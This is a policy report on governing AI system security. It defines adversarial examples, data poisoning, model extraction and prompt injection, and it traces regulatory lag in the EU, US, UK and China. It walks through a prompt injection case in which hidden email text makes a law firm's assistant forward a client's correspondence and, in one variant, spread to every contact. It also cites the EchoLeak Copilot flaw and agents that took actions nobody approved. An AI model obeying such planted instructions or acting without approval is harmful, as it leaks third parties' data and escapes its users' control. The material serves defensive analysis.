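# Governing the security of AI systems: why rules trail deployment, and what the early regulation of software shows

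## What AI security is and who has tried to govern it

AI security is the protection of AI systems against people who try to deceive, corrupt, copy or hijack them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) use "model" only for the mathematical object that training produces, and count the software, sensors, rules and hardware around it as parts of the system. Following ordinary computer security, they define a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a system's security policy, whether or not that policy is written down.

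AI security deals with deliberate attacks on AI systems. *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* (Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues), a survey the British government commissioned from Queen's University Belfast, counts only risks that involve malicious intent. It leaves out safety, reliability and bias, as well as the use of AI to defend computer networks. *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (Herpig, 2019) leaves out the use of machine learning to break into computers. If an AI assistant that handles email misreads a request and forwards a confidential letter to the wrong person, that is a safety failure. If a criminal uses the assistant to write fraud letters, it is serving as a hacking tool. It is an AI security problem if an outsider manipulates the assistant into giving the letter away.

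American agencies now make a similar distinction. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department body that develops measurement methods and standards, published a list of practices for handling incidents with AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions towards a goal. Its partners were the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps federal bodies and operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target, while in a "control incident" the AI is the source of the trouble. An agent that obeys text planted by an attacker is treated as having been instructed, so its conduct is not by itself a control incident. The document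 uses the phrase "super intelligence" throughout. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order tells agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

### Written code and trained models

A programmer who builds a spam filter by hand writes rules, such as blocking any message with a certain phrase or allowing any message from a certain address. Someone else can later read the rules, find the faulty one and correct it. A machine-learning filter contains no such list. Its developer collects examples of spam and ordinary mail, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs fit the examples. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, puts the number of parameters at anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions. Training picks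 up whatever patterns the data contains, without separating those the developer wanted from accidental ones.

This gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not. They can corrupt a model by tampering with its training data, a risk conventional programs avoid because, as Herpig pointed out, they do not learn from such data. The company running the model may also have acquired the data from third parties it cannot supervise. And because programmers did not write the model's rules, they cannot look up what it will do with an unfamiliar input or delete the line that made it fail. This is one reason Musser and colleagues expected many AI flaws to be hard to patch.

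### The main kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. Lohn made one from a photograph of Healy Hall, a turreted building at Georgetown University. A common image classifier labeled the original a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After changes a person would hardly notice, it labeled the image a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The method also works on physical objects. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes how researchers misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

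Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In one of Lohn's examples, an attacker wants to get malware past an antivirus program that learns from experience. The attacker first spreads harmless code that resembles the malware, and the program learns to treat such code as safe.

Model copying, or "model extraction" in the technical literature, means recording enough of a model's answers to build a close imitation of it. The attacker gets something the owner wanted to keep to itself and can use the copy to prepare other attacks.

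In a private data extraction attack, an attacker gets a model to reveal private information from its training data or from files it can access. A company that sells medical diagnoses might delete its patient records after training and still leak private information about patients, because an attacker can sometimes work out from the model's answers whose records it was trained on.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text in directly or, in the indirect form, hide it in material the model will read later. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains an invisible line telling the recruiter's AI to approve the candidate. He wrote it in December 2025 for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part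 of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on computer security.

### An assistant that reads email

Suppose a law firm gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email and can send messages for them. A stranger emails one of the lawyers. The message looks ordinary, but it contains hidden instructions for the assistant to forward all correspondence about a certain client to an outside address. Later the lawyer asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The assistant's software combines its standing instructions, the lawyer's request and the text of the emails into a single prompt. The model predicts what should come next, which may be a command to send the correspondence, and the software carries it out. The stranger can therefore obtain the correspondence without stealing a password, breaking into the firm's network or getting the lawyer to click on anything.

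The model cannot reliably refuse because, as David C explains, current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Both reach the model as a run of tokens (words or pieces of words) from which it predicts the next one. Developers can train a model to prioritize the instructions of its rightful operator, but this mitigation makes the attack less likely to succeed without removing the weakness. The damage can also extend beyond one leak. Vassilev and colleagues describe a version in which the planted text includes an instruction to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book, so that the attack spreads by itself.

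*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, documents a similar case in a major product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. A flaw let an outsider extract an organisation's data by sending one crafted email, with no action by the recipient. Security researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Willison (2025) notes that the fix was out by 11 June. By October 2026 criminals were trying the same idea. Mascellino (2026) reports that the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails written to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

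Apart from the attacker, the law firm's case involves four parties. The model developer trained the language model and sells access to it. The product maker built the assistant on that model, wrote its standing instructions and gave it the ability to send email. The customer is the law firm, which bought the assistant and decided which mailboxes it could access. The person harmed is the client, who has no contract with the developer or the product maker and may never have heard of the assistant.

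The developer could have trained the model to resist better, the product maker could have restricted what it may do, and the firm could have kept sensitive mailboxes out of its reach, but the client could have done nothing. In practice, these roles are often less clearly divided. One company may be both developer and product maker. Or, as Musser and colleagues observe, different organisations may own a base model and the adapted version that a customer uses, which makes it hard to say whose flaw it is.

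The product maker can apply the most direct remedy in this case. David C passes on a rule that Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in an online discussion: while a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. A stranger cannot send mail from the lawyer's account, so the assistant should not be able to either while a stranger's message is in its prompt. But this rule also prevents the assistant from answering strangers unaided, and the firm may have bought it to do that.

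### Guidance, frameworks, standards, statutes and liability

A government could use several methods to get product makers to adopt the restriction on sending. The methods differ mainly in who can enforce them.

The restriction currently exists as guidance, so a product maker that ignores the NCSC's blog breaks no law, and no official can punish it. Much of what governments have published on AI security is also voluntary, including the incident practices of October 2026. The NIST catalogue carries a notice that its contents are voluntary and lack the force of law.

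A framework is an organised set of recommended practices that a company works through as it designs, builds and runs a system. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known American one. Under such a framework, the restriction on sending would be one of many possible measures, and the company would judge for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Outsiders cannot enforce a framework unless a contract or law requires the company to follow it.

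A technical standard states requirements that a product can be checked against. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has issued one on baseline cyber security for AI models and systems, and David C aligned his advice with it. Companies follow standards by choice, but a customer can write a standard into a contract and sue if the supplier falls short, and a certifier can refuse a certificate. European law has a stronger variety, the harmonised standard, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks standards bodies to write in support of a particular law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, regulators must presume that a product that follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers. A maker may still comply in another way, but must then show that it has done so.

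A statute is a law passed by a legislature. Regulators can investigate and penalise those who break it, prosecutors can bring charges if the breach is a crime, and courts make the final decision. Some statutes bind attackers, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. Musser and colleagues were unsure how much of it applies to attacks on AI, because many of its provisions depend on unauthorised access to a computer, and many attackers don't need that access. The stranger in the example only sent an email. Other statutes bind companies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, has used a general law against unfair and deceptive business practices to pursue firms that failed to protect customers' data. Musser and colleagues thought it easy to imagine similar action over vulnerable AI systems, though they knew of no such case and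 described the commission's authority as uncertain.

Liability is the duty to pay for harm, and the person harmed enforces it by suing. The client might sue the law firm for breach of contract and the product maker for negligence, and a judge would decide, after the event, whether it was careless to let the assistant send mail while reading mail from a stranger. American plaintiffs seldom get that far. Musser and colleagues list the obstacles: doubt over whether the company owed the plaintiff a duty of care, limits on recovering purely financial losses, and disclaimers in the terms of sale. They found that almost no case produces a clear ruling on liability for poor security.

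### How the policy field formed

Machine-learning researchers worked on these attacks long before anyone in government did. Vassilev and colleagues trace the study of evasion to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. In 2004 two groups showed how to craft messages that simple spam filters would misclassify, and by 2008 others had poisoned the training of a spam filter and of a program for recognising computer worms. In 2013 teams led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples, and Szegedy's team showed that it worked on the deep neural networks then transforming image recognition. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues date the field from that year.

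For most of the following decade it remained an academic pursuit. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues analysed 415 documents from 2013 to 2023, of which 323 were academic papers, 41 came from standards organisations, 31 from industry and 20 from governments. Few if any of the academic papers offered recommendations, and 60 percent presented attacks that required complete knowledge of the target model, which real attackers rarely have. Officials deciding what to require of companies would have found little guidance in this work.

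Policy institutes began to fill the gap at the end of the 2010s. Herpig's paper, which a Berlin think tank published in October 2019, grew out of a working group whose members included people from Germany's federal information security office, Mozilla and OpenAI. He wrote that the contest between attack and defence was familiar to technical researchers but did not yet seem to interest politicians much. NIST issued a first draft of its catalogue of attacks in the same month. Lohn's primer followed in December 2020 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Georgetown University had set up the year before. In 2021 Andrew Grotto and James Dempsey wrote a working paper on how to report and manage flaws in AI systems.

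Dempsey and Lohn then helped organise a workshop that brought these circles together. CSET and the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held it in July 2022 for security staff from industry, academic researchers, lawyers and government officials, including people from Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and the Pentagon's AI office. According to Musser and colleagues' report, published in April 2023, most participants agreed that companies should handle AI flaws through existing cybersecurity processes as far as possible, and that it was too early for comprehensive legislation on liability. The workshop took place some months before the release of ChatGPT, when assistants like the law firm's were not yet in common use.

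The field was small, and people moved between organisations within it. Jonathan Spring, another of the organisers, went from a software security institute at Carnegie Mellon University to CISA. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft, also an organiser, wrote *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* (2023) for general readers with Hyrum Anderson and Schneier. Anderson later helped to write the NIST catalogue.

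Security agencies have since taken up the subject, with a particular interest in agents. In May 2026 the NCSC and its counterparts in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on agents, and in August the NCSC added interim guidance after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had approved, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. The August guidance recommends that an agent have its own identity, separate from any human user's, only the permissions its task requires, and a way to be halted at once. These measures are only advice, which a company selling an assistant to the law firm can disregard.

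## How far rules trail deployment, and the explanations offered

Regulatory lag is the time between the public demonstration of a security problem and an enforceable duty to deal with it. Splitting the lag into three stages shows where the time went. Recognition lasts from the demonstration until a public authority asks suppliers, in a proposal or published advice, to deal with the problem. Decision lasts from then until a legislature or regulator adopts a binding rule. Application lasts from adoption until the rule becomes enforceable.

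The start and end of each stage are partly a matter of judgement. Dating adversarial examples from the spam-filter attacks of 2004 would add nine years to the total. Ending the recognition stage at NIST's first draft catalogue in October 2019, instead of at the first legislative proposal, would move eighteen months from the recognition stage to the decision stage and leave the total unchanged.

### Adversarial examples

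Szegedy's team posted its paper on adversarial examples in December 2013. The European Commission formally recognized the problem seven years and four months later, in April 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. Its draft already required the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, to guard against adversarial examples. The EU adopted the Act another three years and two months later, in June 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to NYSBA's *The Impact of the EU AI Act*, but the security duty for high-risk systems was to start only on 2 August 2026.

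The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Member states approved it on 29 June 2026 amid worries that companies and regulators were not ready, as Pala (2026) reported. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Makers of stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and makers of high-risk systems built into other products have until 2 August 2028.

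The lag from December 2013 to December 2027 is fourteen years, or 168 months. Recognition, the period before the Commission proposed anything, took 88 months, more than half of the total. The decision took another 38, and application will take 42. The postponement accounts for 16 of those 42 months, less than a tenth of the whole lag.

These figures are for high-risk systems. Since August 2025, another part of the Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and secure them. The Commission gained the power to fine those makers a year later.

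### Prompt injection

Prompt injection became public in September 2022, when Willison named it. In November 2023, 14 months later, the NCSC and CISA published voluntary joint guidelines on secure AI development that mention it. Britain issued a voluntary code of practice in January 2025, and ETSI published a European standard based on that code, also voluntary, in December 2025, 39 months after the attack became public.

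One statute names prompt injection, but it places the duty on the Pentagon rather than its suppliers. The US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to produce a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems. The policy must address threats including "adversarial prompt injection", model extraction and data leakage. Congress can hold the department to account if the policy is late or poor, but no one can use the section to penalise a company whose AI assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email.

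The next section of the same act, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and then to change its procurement rules so that contractors must follow it. The framework has to cover data poisoning and "adversarial tampering". The section does not name prompt injection, though a lawyer could argue that tampering includes it. It sets a deadline for a progress report but none for changing the procurement rules.

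Some American contractors already have binding duties. On 19 October 2026, a contract clause on language models that handle government data took effect at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours, then send daily updates. A prompt injection that exposed an agency's files would trigger this duty. MeriTalk also describes requirements on where data may go, subcontractors and human oversight, but none specifically on prompt injection.

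China may have a mandatory standard for AI agents sooner. Its internet regulator has proposed one that would cover agents' permissions, their use of tools, human intervention in high-risk operations and the protection of inputs and outputs, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). In late July, MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported that the project had recently won approval, so the drafters can proceed. The proposed standard is separate from the security guidelines on agents that China's standards committee issued on 1 July, which are listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026).

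In Europe, the AI Act's wording on inputs designed to make a model err may cover prompt injection, but only in high-risk systems, and a law firm's email assistant would probably not count as one. The German law firm Heuking (2026) sees a more immediate connection to the Act's duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which has applied since February 2025, and advises companies to warn employees about manipulation through prompt injection. Prompt injection is the firm's own example of what to teach, and training would not have stopped the attack on the lawyer, who only asked for a summary.

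As of December 2026, no enforceable duty on suppliers appears to mention prompt injection by name, though individual contracts may well do so without outsiders knowing.

| Stage | Adversarial examples, EU high-risk systems | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | December 2013 | September 2022 |
| Authority asks suppliers to act | April 2021 (after 7 years 4 months) | November 2023 (after 1 year 2 months) |
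| Binding rule on suppliers adopted | June 2024 (after a further 3 years 2 months) | None that names it |
| Rule applies | 2 December 2027 (after a further 3 years 6 months) | None that names it |
| Lag | 14 years | 4 years 3 months so far |

Governments recognized attacks on AI about six times faster than they had recognized attacks on earlier software, and they now publish advice much sooner. They have not yet decided to make rules that bind anyone.

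### American federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence from American policy. It examined 684 federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that CSET set up. Each document's latest major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The sample includes proposals as well as enacted laws, so it measures what officials and legislators paid attention to more than what they required.

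A language model scored every document on 24 kinds of risk. A risk scored 1 if the document did not mention it, 2 if it got no more than a few sentences, and 3 if the document set out explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph. The security of AI systems came up in 332 documents (49 percent), more than any other risk, but only 73 of those (22 percent) reached the top score for it. The equivalent share was 44 percent for lack of transparency and 43 percent for unfair discrimination. Hung and colleagues note that some documents tell agencies to draw up a roadmap for managing security vulnerabilities but give no criteria for assessing it.

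The scores have weaknesses. The project chose its model by comparing several models with human experts on only six documents, and Hung and colleagues call for more validation. The security category also includes flaws in development tools and hardware. Still, modest scoring errors would not close the gap between 332 and 73.

The study has much less evidence on the time from proposal to enactment. It gives three examples, of 435, 445 and 664 days, and no average. The first concerned changes to systems used against human trafficking, the second AI training for federal purchasing staff, and the third a research fellowship at the National Weather Service. None dealt with AI security, and Hung and colleagues chose them to illustrate provisions that took more than a year. The examples show that a minor AI provision can take more than a year in Congress, but not that it usually does. Hung and colleagues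 compare these times with the gap between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which was less than 100 days.

### How widely companies use agents

Good figures on the adoption of AI agents are hard to find. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) reports that 78 percent of organisations use AI of any kind, but gives no separate rate for agents. It cites a survey for the claim that companies actively monitor 47.1 percent of their deployed agents, but elsewhere gives 47.1 percent as the unmonitored share. Under either reading, companies monitor about half of their agents. In another survey it cites, from March 2026, 38 percent of organisations tracked AI traffic from end to end and 17 percent monitored interactions between agents.

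These numbers are second-hand, and some come from companies that sell security services, but they are enough to establish that deployment came before the rules. Companies were running agents, many of them unmonitored, by March 2026 at the latest. That is seven months before GSA's clause took effect and 21 months before the AI Act's security duty is due to apply to high-risk systems.

### Why recognition can be slow

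David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, offered a general explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. The harms become clear once many people use it, but by then companies have built on it and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Regulators therefore tend to act before they understand the harms or after the technology has become hard to change.

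The second half of this argument fits both timelines better than the first. Forbidding assistants to send mail while reading a stranger's message would have been easy before anyone sold such assistants, but now it would remove a feature customers pay for. The first half fits less well because researchers described prompt injection two months before the release of ChatGPT, when almost no company had connected a language model to its mailboxes. Collingridge could reply that he meant the consequences for society, and in 2022 nobody knew who would use the attack or how much harm it would do. Even so, regulators had more information than he assumed is available at that stage.

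A related explanation is that legislators respond to harm they can see, and few attacks were publicly documented. Companies have little reason to publicise attacks on their AI systems, and criminals may not bother with such attacks while ordinary hacking works. This explanation works well for the years after 2013, when the attacks were still largely academic, but less well for prompt injection. The NCSC and CISA mentioned prompt injection in their guidelines more than a year before Aim Labs reported the Copilot flaw and almost three years before Barracuda found criminals trying it. The agencies noticed the attack despite the shortage of victims, though that shortage may still have kept legislators from imposing binding rules.

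Visible harm may also be growing. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite an IBM report in which security incidents involving an organisation's own AI models rose in a year from 13 to 21 percent of all breaches. But 92 percent of the organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls, so many of these incidents may have been ordinary break-ins that happened to involve AI.

The third explanation is that securing an AI system takes knowledge of both machine learning and computer security, which most organisations keep in different teams. Each team can reasonably regard the problem as the other's, so nobody presses for a fix or tells outsiders that one is needed. *Why policymakers worldwide must prioritise security for AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a survey in which 25 of 28 businesses said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The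 article relies heavily on a security vendor's white paper, but Microsoft conducted the survey, and the respondents included Fortune 500 companies and governments.

Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, describe the same problem in government. IT, security, legal and procurement departments each have a formal mandate, but none of them covers a front-line employee's use of an AI tool, so no department has to answer for it when something goes wrong. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not yet tested it with interviews or case studies. Such divisions account for some of the delay over adversarial examples. By the time prompt injection appeared, however, NIST, CSET and others had spent several years bringing the two groups of specialists together, and official recognition came quickly. The split may persist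 inside the organisations that buy AI, where it would delay their response to advice more than the publication of that advice.

### Why decisions take so long

The most familiar explanation is the pacing problem. Technology changes quickly, while laws change through consultations, votes and transition periods that are hard to shorten much. By the time a rule written for one generation of products takes effect, the next generation has arrived. Salahuddin and colleagues describe a version of this called "speed asymmetry", in which an employee can take up a new AI tool in minutes but an organisation needs months or years to write and introduce a policy for it. They point to Britain in 2023, when the Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive information into generative AI tools that many of them were already using.

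The pacing argument, that technology changes faster than lawmakers can respond, explains only part of the delay in regulating adversarial examples. The attack addressed in the 2021 draft of the AI Act was essentially the one Szegedy's team had described in 2013, so the delay over those seven years came from lawmakers not having started rather than from changes in the attack. The argument better explains what came afterwards, when ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. It also fits prompt injection, since the chatbots of 2022 became agents with access to email within a few years.

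Legal procedure is not always slow, though. GSA released the first draft of its clause in March 2026, and the clause took effect seven months later, in October. The agency moved this quickly by changing its own purchasing rules through a "deviation" and leaving formal rulemaking, with its notice and comment period, until afterwards. A government can change its purchasing rules much faster than it can legislate for everyone, but those rules apply only to the companies that sell to it.

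Quick decisions can also be easy to reverse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the executive order often described as the most comprehensive federal action on AI lasted fifteen months before a later administration revoked it, while NIST's voluntary framework survived.

Another explanation is that standards bodies are slow. Legislators write duties in general terms and leave the detail to technical standards, which take time because standards bodies work by consensus among many members. Until the standards are finished, companies cannot be sure how to comply, and legislators come under pressure to wait. This could help explain the 16 months that the EU added to the AI Act's timetable, but not the 88 months before there was a law to write standards for. With prompt injection, the standard came first. ETSI finished it in December 2025, and a year later no European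 duty that names the attack has followed.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human companions, and the final version followed in April 2026. SESEC expects the accompanying mandatory standard to be approved in April 2027, sixteen months after the draft rules. The EU took more than twice as long to go from proposing the AI Act to adopting it, though the Act is a much broader law. The Chinese proposal on agents has still met the familiar complaints that nobody has defined an "agent" clearly, that the technology is immature, and that binding rules this early could hold back innovation.

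The last explanation is industry resistance. A new duty imposes costs on a few companies that know about it and can afford lobbyists, while its benefits are spread thinly over people who have mostly never heard of it. Officials hear far more from the companies and respond by delaying or weakening the duty. The drafts of GSA's clause show this unusually clearly. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the March draft banned AI components made or controlled by non-American entities and drew heavy criticism for its breadth. GSA dropped the ban in June, but the June draft still covered any contract in which a language model would process government data and required a report of any incident affecting anyone who handled the data. The final version applies only where the language model is a material feature of what the government is buying, and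 it requires reports only of incidents that may affect the data.

In August the PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked for a narrower scope and a phased timetable. GSA published the final clause on 28 September and put it into effect three weeks later, although it applied the clause automatically only to new solicitations. Lobbying seems to have narrowed the duty without delaying it much. Some of the narrowing may have been sensible, since reports of incidents that never touched government data could make it harder to notice the ones that did.

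Company resistance cannot explain the delay in the early years of either timeline, because no one had yet proposed duties for companies to resist. In the United States, some opposition to binding rules also comes from within government. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Congress declined in July 2025 to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but an executive order that December created a task force to challenge such laws in court and placed conditions on some federal funds for states that have them.

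### Buyers who cannot judge and sellers who do not pay

If customers demanded secure assistants, product makers would have a reason to build them without waiting for a law. Two older arguments explain why customers may not demand them.

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof considered used cars, whose sellers know more about their condition than buyers do. The same reasoning applies to AI assistants. Suppose a secure assistant costs its maker £60 a month per user and an insecure one costs £40. A buyer who could tell them apart would pay up to £70 for the secure one and £45 for the other. If buyers can't tell them apart and believe that half of the assistants on sale are secure, they will pay at most the average, £57.50. The maker of the secure assistant then loses at least £2.50 a month on every user, and either leaves the market or stops paying for security. Once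 only insecure assistants remain, buyers pay at most £45. The market has lost the secure assistant, even though it was worth £10 a month more than it cost to provide and the insecure one is worth only £5 more.

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, applied this reasoning to software in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) and argued that security also depends on who bears the loss. His example was cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was nearly impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered waves of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they had reason to spend the money well. Anderson also argued that software markets reward the company that ships first, so a firm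 that delays a product to secure it may lose the market to a faster rival.

Both conditions hold for the law firm's assistant. The client bears much of the loss from a leak, and the firm cannot easily test how well the model resists hidden instructions. Some evidence suggests that large buyers are no better placed to judge this. Salahuddin and colleagues observe that standard government procurement evaluates cost, the vendor's stability and contract performance, but not whether a model can withstand attack. GSA's clause requires contractors to check their subcontractors, but according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), they may rely on the subcontractors' own attestations and existing certificates. These checks help only if the certificates measure resistance to attacks on AI.

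The argument has limits. Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw within about five months of Aim Labs' report, though no AI-specific law required it to. A well-known company with large corporate customers has a reputation to lose, so sellers do bear some of the harm from security flaws. But the attack is dangerous because of a feature that every competitor offers, and a company loses less by fixing one reported flaw than by giving up that feature.

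Akerlof and Anderson were explaining bad products, and applying their argument to late laws is an inference. People in the client's position are scattered and can rarely trace a leak back to an assistant, so they have little reason to lobby anyone. Legislators don't hear from buyers or victims, because buyers do not know what they are missing and victims do not know what happened. With that inference included, this explanation best fits both timelines, since it applies before any rule exists and while officials are drafting one. Pacing and entrenchment fit the later stages of both. Split expertise and the shortage of known attacks better explain the delay for adversarial examples, which took seven years to be recognized, than for prompt injection, which took fourteen months. Slow standards explain only a late part of the European timeline. Two cases are too few to rule out any of these explanations,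 and several of the causes probably worked together.

### Whether the lag is a fault

A long lag does not prove that anyone should have acted sooner. In 2014 no engineer knew how to make a model immune to adversarial examples, so companies could not have complied with a law that required it. A law that prescribed a particular defence might have tied them to a method that researchers broke the following year. Congress addressed a similar worry in Section 1513, which directs the Secretary of Defense to weigh the security benefits of any new requirement against how much it would slow AI development. Waiting is easiest to justify while it produces knowledge needed for a better rule. That justification has become weaker for prompt injection. Nobody can yet make a model immune to it, but since December 2025 the NCSC has recommended a restriction on privileges that a regulator could write into a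 rule and check.

The other reply to complaints about lag is that general law already applies. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) points out that in Europe data protection and product safety law apply to AI alongside the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required appropriate security for personal data since May 2018. That enforceable duty covers leaks of personal data through prompt injection and existed four years before anyone named the attack, so on that measure there was no lag. Hung and colleagues similarly concede that in the United States finance and health care get little attention in AI-specific documents but are heavily regulated in general, and that their sample leaves out most general laws.

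This answer is good but incomplete. If the law firm were in Paris, a data protection authority could investigate and fine it after the leak. The authority could perhaps also act against the product maker, if that company processed the data on the firm's behalf, but a developer that only supplied the model might face no action at all. The GDPR also protects only information about people, so in a stolen file of merger plans it would cover only the names. And with only the word "appropriate" to go on, the firm must decide for itself, before any regulator or court has ruled on the point, whether an assistant that reads email from strangers should also be able to send email.

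## The view that existing cybersecurity practice should be extended to AI

A law firm that must provide "appropriate" security for an AI assistant already has security practices for its other software, and many specialists think it should start with those. They want governments to add AI to the frameworks and controls that security teams already use instead of creating separate ones.

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure AI agents. The notice (Federal Register, 2026) set a deadline of 9 March, and more than 930 organisations and individuals commented, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed more than 80 substantive comments and found that the most common position was to extend the existing regime rather than build a new one. It names Amazon, Microsoft, CSET and Hitachi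 among the supporters of this view. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the comments for NIST, also found wide agreement that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting.

Most of these commenters were companies and trade associations, and an addition to voluntary guidance costs them less than a new law. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for this view than the reasons they gave.

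### Why extend existing practice

Dempsey and Grotto supported extension well before the consultation. *Addressing the Security Risks of AI* (Dempsey, 2023) proposed starting from the assumption that "AI security is a subset of cybersecurity", and he and Grotto argued against a separate governance and policy track for it. Dempsey thought it unclear what an AI security law would contain or how it would differ from the cybersecurity law already developing. He preferred that agencies explain how their existing rules apply to attacks on AI, as the Federal Trade Commission and New York's financial regulator had done for AI bias and discrimination law. A separate track could also widen the split between machine-learning and security staff, because each group would follow its own rules.

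The history of software offers some support for this view. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output over the billing records stored there, and it did. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider gets it to misuse authority that the outsider lacks. The law firm's assistant is a confused deputy when it forwards mail for a stranger. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, in which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, summarizes Amazon's filing, lists this problem among the familiar risks that carry over directly to agents.

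The comparison is limited because the compiler's programmers could make it check whose authority it was using for each file, but a language model cannot reliably keep the lawyer's instructions apart from the stranger's. Perplexity, whose agents serve millions of users, told NIST that agents change old assumptions about the separation of code from data and the limits of a program's authority (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*).

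Supporters of extending existing practice answer that security should not depend on the model at all. AWS recommends a "security box", which is ordinary software around the agent that checks every action against fixed rules. If an attacker manipulated the model into requesting a forbidden action, the software would still block it. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited attacks that beat defences against manipulation more than 90 percent of the time. That success rate is a reason to put the rules outside the model.

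Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can use, the "harness" (the software that runs the model through a task) and the environment in which everything runs. A model that obeys text planted by an attacker can do little harm in a closed environment with few tools, but far more if it can reach every file and a store of passwords. Anthropic therefore advises organisations to worry less about whether someone could compromise the model and more about how much damage would follow.

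According to Cybersecurity Dive, BSA, a software trade association, told NIST that fixed rules are hard to apply to agents because they move between tools and behave unpredictably. This is a serious problem for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody knows in advance what its users will ask for. An assistant that only summarises email is much easier to confine. Anthropic accepts that a general-purpose agent needs broad access and that the other layers must then provide more of the protection.

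Supporters of extension disagree about whether it should remain voluntary. Dempsey wanted regulators to start insisting that companies deal with AI flaws under cybersecurity law. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted NIST to put its advice on agents into existing publications but, according to Cybersecurity Dive, warned against mandates that could lock in security methods before the field had found the best ones. Anthropic likewise asked the government to favour measurement and information-sharing over technical mandates.

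### From a general framework to particular controls

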